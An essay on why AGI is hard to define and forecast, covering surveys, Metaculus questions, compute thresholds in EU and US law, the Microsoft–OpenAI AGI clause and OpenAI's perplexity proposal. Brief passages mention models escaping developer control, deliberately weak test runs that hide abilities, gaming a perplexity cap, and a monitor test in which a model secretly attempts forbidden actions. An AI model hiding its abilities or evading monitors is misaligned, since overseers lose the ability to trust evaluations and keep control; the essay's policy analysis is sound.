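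An analyst at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, met a similar difficulty when comparing well-known AI forecasters. They supposedly shared a definition, that AI can do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people, but the analyst admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. The comparison can still show whether each person's forecast date is moving, as long as nobody switches definitions, but an average of the dates would mean much less.

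### Two questions that should have similar answers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* "better and more cheaply than human workers" without human help, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

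The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of the first event by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

This is odd, because occupations are made up of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could do everything that a surgeon or a lorry driver does. The second event should therefore happen no later than the first, yet the researchers put it 69 years later.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, people considered four particular jobs and named one that would be among the last to be automated, and thinking about examples may have made automation seem harder. Some may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Others may have predicted when employers would actually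 replace people, despite the instructions. In the last two cases, people would have forecast a different event from the one in the question, so even a careful definition doesn't guarantee that everyone forecasts the same thing.

But not all of the confusion comes from definitions. The survey also asked about each event in two ways. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the event had a certain probability, and the other half gave its probability within a certain number of years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the typical answers:

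| Event | Median answer for the years until a 50% chance | Median answer for the chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 20 | 30% |
| Machines can do every occupation | 70 | 2% |

In the first row, people who answered in years gave the event a 50% chance of happening within 20 years, while people who answered in probabilities gave it 30%. Both groups were judging the same event, so a better definition of AGI would not remove this difference.

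Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two descriptions of one event and pools all the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Pooling is reasonable if the respondents had one event in mind. If they didn't, 2073 has the same problem as 2045 in the example of the four forecasters. He does show why papers should report both dates or a combination of them. Of seven later papers that cited either date, six gave only the much earlier date for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations.

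### Forecasts with written criteria

The forecasting website Metaculus tries to avoid these problems by publishing detailed conditions for each question. It has two well-known questions on AGI, both from 2020. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

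In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that AI had met all of these conditions except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited the three successes to three different models, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the question requires one system to meet every condition. A later model could probably meet all three, but someone still has to run the tests. Conditions can also become impossible to check. A separate question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), was resolved as "Ambiguous".

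The harder question, which Barnett (2020) wrote under the title *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has four conditions. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves most of the wording as it stood in March 2026. One system has to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it;
- follow instructions to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, given suitable robot arms;
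- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions in many subjects;
- solve programming problems from a benchmark called APPS.

People disagree about whether passing the four tests would show generality. All the tasks are short, so a system might pass and still be unable to do an office job that takes weeks of continuous work. A system that could do every office job would also fail if it couldn't build the car. The usual defence is that the system has to be unified. The easier question, in a passage that the researcher Andy Matuschak copied into his notes, rules out a system "cobbled together" from specialised parts. A single system that could do four such different things could probably do many others if nobody had trained it for the tests, but the tests are public, and developers can train for them.

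The wording has changed too. A second site has a copy of an earlier version, also titled *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which requires at least 75% in every exam subject as well as the 90% average. Without the 75% minimum, a system could score zero in one of the 57 subjects and still pass by averaging 91.6% in the others.

The Metaculus community's estimate moved later, then returned to almost the same date. In February 2025 the median was April 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late 2026 and a quarter after early 2038. By October 2025 the median was October 2033. In early December 2026 the question was still open and the estimate was 15 April 2030. Several hundred more people had joined by then, so these figures do not show how many of the original forecasters changed their minds.

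The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks about something much more demanding. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as an AI system on the market that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well professionals performed in 2025.
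- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Fixing the standard at 2025 keeps it from rising as people change jobs or improve. The forecasters estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the institute's panel would agree that such a system existed. Counting votes guarantees a result, but it also means that the forecasters are partly predicting each other's opinions.

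The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI this century. Assuming it arrives this century, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047. People who quote 2050 often leave out the assumption. With an 80% chance of arrival this century, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

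A footnote in the same article instead describes AGI as a system that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and it does not mention cost. AGI could easily arrive on different dates under the two definitions.

The twenty-year gap between the forecasts of 2030 on Metaculus and 2050 here may not reflect a serious disagreement about the speed of progress. The same person could consistently expect a machine to pass four short tests in 2030 and to outperform excellent professionals in every desk job in 2050.

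### Forecasts of narrower quantities

Forecasts of particular numbers are much easier to check. In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. His own forecasts for two benchmarks, in mathematics and programming, were more optimistic than most, but still far too low:

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
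|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

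The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. As recently as that summer, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of such a solution in 2026 at only 5%, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026).

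Not every forecast was too low. Todd's guess that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports that a group's pooled forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue.

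Forecasters who predict these quantities can learn from their mistakes. Todd found that when a benchmark score is low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. He had treated it like going from 10% to 12%, and he says his forecasts were more accurate after he corrected this. Someone who predicted "AGI by 2030" would have to wait until 2030 for a comparable lesson, and might then spend years arguing about whether the prediction had come true.

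However, narrow forecasts do not settle when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about human-level AI. For example, Eli Lifland's median date for AGI was then around 2031, while Ege Erdil has argued that AGI is several decades away. A crucial difference is how much they think benchmarks show about real work.

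### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that looking for AGI's arrival date is a mistake. In AI Snake Oil in May 2025, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and it changed the war and world politics almost at once. They expect AGI to have no such unmistakable moment and no such immediate effects.

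Their main reason is that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity and computers took decades to transform work, because businesses had to develop products, train staff and reorganise. They argue that better AI will face the same delays, so crossing some threshold of ability will not suddenly change the economy. They give a similar answer to fears of losing control. An AI system that gains *capability*, meaning it gets better at solving set tasks, does not automatically gain *power* to change the world, because that power depends on what people allow it to do.

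They then argue that no kind of definition can identify the moment AGI arrives. People care about AGI because of its effects, but whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work depends on laws and businesses as well as on the AI. For example, no system can do all of a medical researcher's job if society forbids AI to run large experiments on patients. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to check, and those based on benchmarks reward high scores rather than success at real work. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

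The argument about delays has held up fairly well, since the effects on GDP and employment are still small. Companies are buying AI faster than most forecasters expected, but even unusually fast adoption can take time. The argument about capability and power is weaker, because it relies on people continuing to withhold power from AI systems even when trusting them would be profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses will have strong reasons not to use AI without oversight, and that regulation can add more. They also accept that they could be wrong about whether AI will rapidly improve itself, and recommend early-warning systems that look for this directly. A definition of AGI wouldn't be a reliable warning, since a system could meet it without being close to improving itself, or the reverse.

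Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) reports a different reason for not waiting for a single AGI moment. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thinks AI's abilities are so uneven that dangerous ones may already exist while others are still weak. Anyone who waited for the last ability to reach the human level would then be preparing too late.

These are good reasons not to organise a plan around one date, but they do not show that forecasting AGI is pointless. An event can be worth forecasting even if nothing dramatic happens on the day. Around 2007, the world's urban population overtook its rural one. Nobody noticed the moment, but planners had good reason to want to know roughly when it would come.

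A vague target can also be good enough while it is far away. The writer Jasmine Sun, in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, thinks of AGI as an aspiration more than a technical milestone, and people can work towards an aspiration for a long time without defining it exactly. Irving compares this to a driver leaving Los Angeles, who doesn't need to know where the Bay Area begins. Suppose that in 2000 AGI had been forecast for 2050 under one definition and 2060 under another. Either date would have justified funding basic research but not retraining accountants. At the end of 2026, dates of 2030 and 2050 are about three and twenty-three years away, and a student choosing a profession might reasonably make a different choice for each.

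How much vagueness matters also depends on which part of a forecast people use. In the 2023 survey, the dates for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart at a 50% chance but ten years apart at a 10% chance (2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations). A government that wanted to prepare for an early arrival had nearly the same reason to start work under either description.

### Targets that could replace AGI

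One substitute is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which the research organisation METR measures for software. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds on, say, 80% of attempts. Forecasters can use this measure without setting a threshold for AGI, and they can check their predictions soon after making them. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

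The measure covers only software, so it provides little evidence about whether AI could teach a class or negotiate a contract. The success rate also matters, because an AI that completes each stage of a five-stage project with 80% reliability finishes the whole project without a failure only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes. The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work but harder to score.

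Another possible target is the automation of AI research, which matters because it could speed up all further progress. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition avoids having to define intelligence, and anyone can see why the choice matters. But no company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess what it would do, and the best evidence would be inside the company. The contest between AI and human research teams in the State of AI Report is easier to judge, but it might miss a gradual change in which people and AI work together and the human contribution shrinks.

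The forecasts of the Automated Coder originally relied on METR's measurements, so the two substitutes are not independent. If the length of software tasks turned out to be a poor guide to research ability, both would be misleading. The AI Futures Project can at least compare new measurements with its forecasts as they arrive. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* did this for the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, the project's scenario of very rapid progress. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in the project's model but only 0.66 times as fast as in its published graph, which contained an error.

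A third option is to define the target by its effects. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a related scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 8 by 2040, and another 35% that it would be at level 9 or 10.

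This target concerns what most people want to know, and it applies whether the effects come from one general system or a thousand specialised ones. But people would have to judge whether a change was as large as electrification, and they could probably do so only long after it had begun. The effects would also depend on investment, laws and public trust. If AI had not reached level 8 by 2040, the machines might not have been capable enough, or people might have decided not to use them, and a forecast of effects alone would not distinguish between these explanations.

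## Whether the concept can support laws and contracts

A forecast that uses a vague definition may end in an argument nobody can settle. A vague law or contract can do more harm, because someone may have to pay a fine or give up a licence before finding out what the words meant. People who write definitions for others to enforce therefore want four things:

- The people bound by the definition can work out in advance whether it applies to them.
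- A regulator or court can apply it using evidence it can actually get.
- Nobody can escape it through a change that makes no real difference.
- Someone has the power to update it, by a known procedure, when the technology changes.

Getting all four at once is hard. A rule based on an exact number gives good notice but is easy to evade. When England began taxing houses by their number of windows in 1696, some owners bricked windows up. A standard such as "take reasonable care" is much harder to evade, but people often can't be sure what it requires until a court has ruled on a similar case.

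Courts can work with vague standards. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, calling it a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is roughly an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares. Judges have long applied the idea to problems like blocked roads and polluted rivers, so later courts can compare new cases with past decisions. Courts have no such body of decisions about AGI. Duties that apply before a product's release also need clearer limits than a lawsuit about harm does, because a company has to know whether it must comply before any harm occurs.

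When a change is gradual, legislators often pick a cutoff. People don't suddenly become wise enough to vote on their eighteenth birthday, but that cutoff is easy to apply and close enough for the purpose. Legislators could deal with the heap puzzle for AGI in the same way if there were an agreed quantity, like age, on which to set the cutoff.

### Generality in European law

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and does not depend on the term AGI. Under Article 3(63), quoted in Open Future (2025), a model qualifies if it displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. How the company sells the model does not matter, but models used only for research before release are exempt.

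This definition requires generality but not an ability to learn after release or a human level of performance, so it avoids the question of which humans to compare a model with. But "significant", "competently" and "wide" are vague. The law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge points out in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that "significant generality" remains undefined.

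The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use training compute as a substitute. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) done in training, each a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

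PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* connects the figure to a passage in the Act's preamble that treats models with at least a billion parameters as significantly general. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with a billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²³ FLOP.

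The choice of number was still partly arbitrary. The Commission suggested 10²² FLOP in a working paper it published for consultation earlier in 2025, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). A model trained with 5 × 10²² FLOP was above the threshold proposed in spring but below the final one set in summer.

The Act itself sets a second threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model is at least as capable as the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk". The company must then test the model for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The company can argue that its model is less capable than the law presumes, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold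 as posing systemic risk, and it must adjust the threshold when changes in technology make that necessary.

A compute threshold works well for notice because companies can estimate compute before training starts. The legal test behind the threshold is less stable because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. A model at the frontier in 2025 could be far behind by the end of 2026 and still be just as dangerous. A fixed threshold, however, covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. The threshold will therefore match the legal test less and less unless someone keeps adjusting one of them.

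### Two American state laws and two difficult models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's higher threshold. The law applies only to models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have extra duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

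New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it added a cost of more than $100 million and did not require a model to be general. It also covered distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model, if the computing for distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's.

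Two hypothetical models illustrate the effect of these differences. The first is very large but can only transcribe speech, and its training exceeds every threshold in the table. The second is small and cheap, imitates a much larger model, and can do nearly everything that model can. Its training falls below all the compute thresholds but costs $6 million.

| Law | Large transcription model | Small capable model |
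|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not general-purpose, because its tasks are narrow | General-purpose if it is general enough; the Commission can designate it as a systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered, because it is not general | Not covered |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Covered, if its computing cost over $100 million | Covered, if the model it imitates is covered |

The Commission's own guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, use the transcription model as an example. Such a model can generate text and exceed 10²³ FLOP without being general-purpose, because it performs only "a narrow set of tasks". So the EU treats compute as evidence of generality and lets better evidence override it. This is a sensible way to use a proxy, but someone has to examine the exceptions, and the threshold gives a company with an unusual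 model less certainty.

California's approach gives the developer of the small model complete certainty, but it would miss a dangerous small model. This problem will probably grow. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halves each year, an ability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations now will take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below the threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but legislators have to adopt them.

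Companies can also add abilities to an existing model without repeating its original training. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on its maker's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. This spares thousands of small businesses that adapt models, but a modification that uses much less compute can still matter a great deal.

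In 2020, the US Congress passed a federal definition of AI that covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This includes many narrow programs. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on future AI, including the route to AGI. A committee can plan for AGI with only a rough idea of what it is. Neither provision makes a company's duties depend on whether its system is an AGI.

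### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For years, under an important contract, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology was supposed to end, at least in part, when OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces how the companies' public statements changed.

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, which defined it in terms of economically valuable work. The two companies could disagree for years about whether a system met that definition. They also had opposite interests in the answer, because an early verdict that a system was AGI would free OpenAI, while a late one would let Microsoft keep its rights for longer.

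In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies set a more concrete test. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

This figure is a very poor definition of general intelligence, and critics have treated it as proof that AGI means nothing. A company earning $10 billion a year from one narrow product would make $100 billion in ten years without its product learning to do anything new. A highly capable general system that OpenAI gave away would fail the test because it would earn nothing. But the test makes sense as a contract term. Investors had accepted a limit on their returns, and the test kept them from losing their rights before OpenAI could pay them that much. In Carnap's terms, it was an explication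 that served its purpose but had almost no similarity to the original concept.

The test was not even fully exact, because it depended on whether systems *could* generate the profits. People might have had to predict future prices, costs and competition to apply it.

In October 2025 the companies added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any AGI declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI also had to keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until verification.

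A panel is useful when two parties don't trust each other's judgement, but its members need to know what they are judging. An expert who followed Chollet and one who followed OpenAI's charter would look for different evidence. The announcement did not specify which standard the panel would use, and in February 2026 the companies said only that the contractual definition and process were unchanged. The 2030 limit was probably the most useful part of the arrangement, because it limited how much could be lost in a disagreement about the research rights.

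Two months later the companies replaced the trigger with dates. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence to its models and products through 2032. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, subject to a total cap but "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the clause had been removed, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported its removal. Siegler quotes remarks from September in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed that the term "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

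The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI is the closest thing to an experiment on whether AGI can work as a contract term. The two companies had good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake. They tried a profit test and then a panel, and ended up with fixed dates and a cap on payments that accountants can check. This counts against using AGI as a trigger, but it is a single case with other possible explanations. The new agreement also let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, and the companies had many commercial reasons to renegotiate. OpenAI said it wanted flexibility and certainty, and did not blame the definition.

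The clause might also have worked better with a different definition. The companies could have listed 500 tasks, specified which people a system would be compared with, and hired testers in advance. That definition might not have matched anyone's idea of AGI, but both sides would have known what they were agreeing to.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the proposal's two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a company should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. The proposal does not set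 the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or provide a penalty.

A limit of this kind requires a scale of intelligence. OpenAI's candidate is perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Some critics, such as Brock (*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, 2026), doubt that intelligence comes in amounts.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, a kind of average probability per token. The perplexity is 1 divided by this average, or 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that other methods mostly harness intelligence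 that comes from training models to predict, and that companies should therefore share their models' perplexity and use it in safety standards.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it falls when developers find more efficient ways to train, which a cap on compute would miss. But companies would first have to agree on how to calculate perplexity. If a second model divides the same passage into two tokens and also gives the whole passage a probability of 1/64, its perplexity is the square root of 64, which is 8. The two models predict the passage equally well but have different scores. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would correct this, though the score would still depend on the choice of text.

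A more serious problem is that perplexity describes a model before the later training in which developers teach it to reason and use tools. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, supports publishing the numbers but finds that they leave out at least half of what matters. OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

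In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this gap using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. On an index that combines many benchmarks, models with the same perplexity improved by 6.9 points a year, while the best models of this type improved by 13.3. If other models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that they may not, especially since a cap would push companies toward the kinds of training it does not limit.

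Companies could also manipulate the measure, since a cap would give them a reason to make their models look weaker than they are, unlike most benchmarks. Ivanov's example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, although it could be as capable as any other model. A regulator would notice that trick, but there may be subtler ones.

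Even an honest score would not show how far a model exceeds people. No perplexity value naturally corresponds to human ability, because predicting the next word as well as a person does is very different from doing a person's job. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observes that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A regulator could set a perplexity limit without knowing what models at that limit could do.

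Altman and Brockman also suggest an approach that depends less on a scale, which is to base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Testers could measure this directly, for example by having a model attempt 100 forbidden actions in secret and counting how many its monitors catch. The result would measure control, which the proposal is meant to protect, rather than intelligence.

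### Rules about particular dangerous abilities

Legislators can also name the abilities that worry them. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by what a model might do, such as giving expert-level help with making a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

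A rule about specific dangerous abilities has advantages over a rule about AGI. A model that could help build a weapon is dangerous even if it can't follow the plot of a film, and a model that passes every test of generality may be safe if it refuses to help build one. Testers can also check for one ability without deciding how much weight to give all the others.

But nobody knows for certain which abilities a model has until someone has tested it, and a list can omit a danger that nobody has thought of. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try and, as with GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, on the software around the model. A company that wanted its model to seem harmless could use poor software or give up early, so a rule about abilities has to specify the tools, time and effort that the tests must use.

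Laws work better when they use both compute and abilities. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much compute it will use, so a compute threshold can determine who has to test their models. The test results can then determine what the company must do about particular dangers. SB 53 and the EU's rules on systemic risk both follow roughly this pattern, and neither requires anyone to decide whether a model is an AGI. Generality still matters in these laws, because a general model can cause harm in ways its makers did not plan for, and regulators want to find such models before they know what each one can do.

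### Who should decide

Aguilera Briones, who devised the DAF-AGI procedure, compares a definition written by a company that gains from the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Such a definition may be technically excellent, but the public has reason to want someone else to check it. Countries that import AI are in an especially weak position if they also import the definitions. Aguilera Briones uses "definitional sovereignty" for a public institution's capacity to contest, certify and revise such definitions and answer to the public for doing so.

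Companies need some role in setting the threshold because they know the most about their models. Pachocki's perplexity figures were not public until OpenAI released them. The release was useful, though he acknowledges that it helps competitors see where the company stands. But OpenAI's knowledge of its models doesn't mean it should choose the threshold, because every company has an interest in limits that its own next model can pass.

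The Microsoft contract had some protection against this, because each company had a reason to resist a definition that favoured the other. But the public had no part in the negotiations, and a definition that both companies liked could still have been bad for it. A pact among AI companies would have the same weakness.

The EU divides the work of defining and classifying models among more parties. Legislators wrote the definition, and the Commission interprets it and adjusts the figures. Companies can contest the classification of their models, and a panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a model that the threshold has missed. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. This process is slow and leaves companies uncertain in unusual cases, but it prevents any single party from both writing the definition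 and deciding whether it has been met.

Governments have interests of their own, such as attracting investment or appearing to lead in a technology. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence", which is now the official name for AI, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Researchers use that name for machines far more capable than any human, but the government can now use it for a program that sorts email. But an executive order cannot amend a statute, so the definition that Congress passed in 2020 still determines the scope of the laws that use it.
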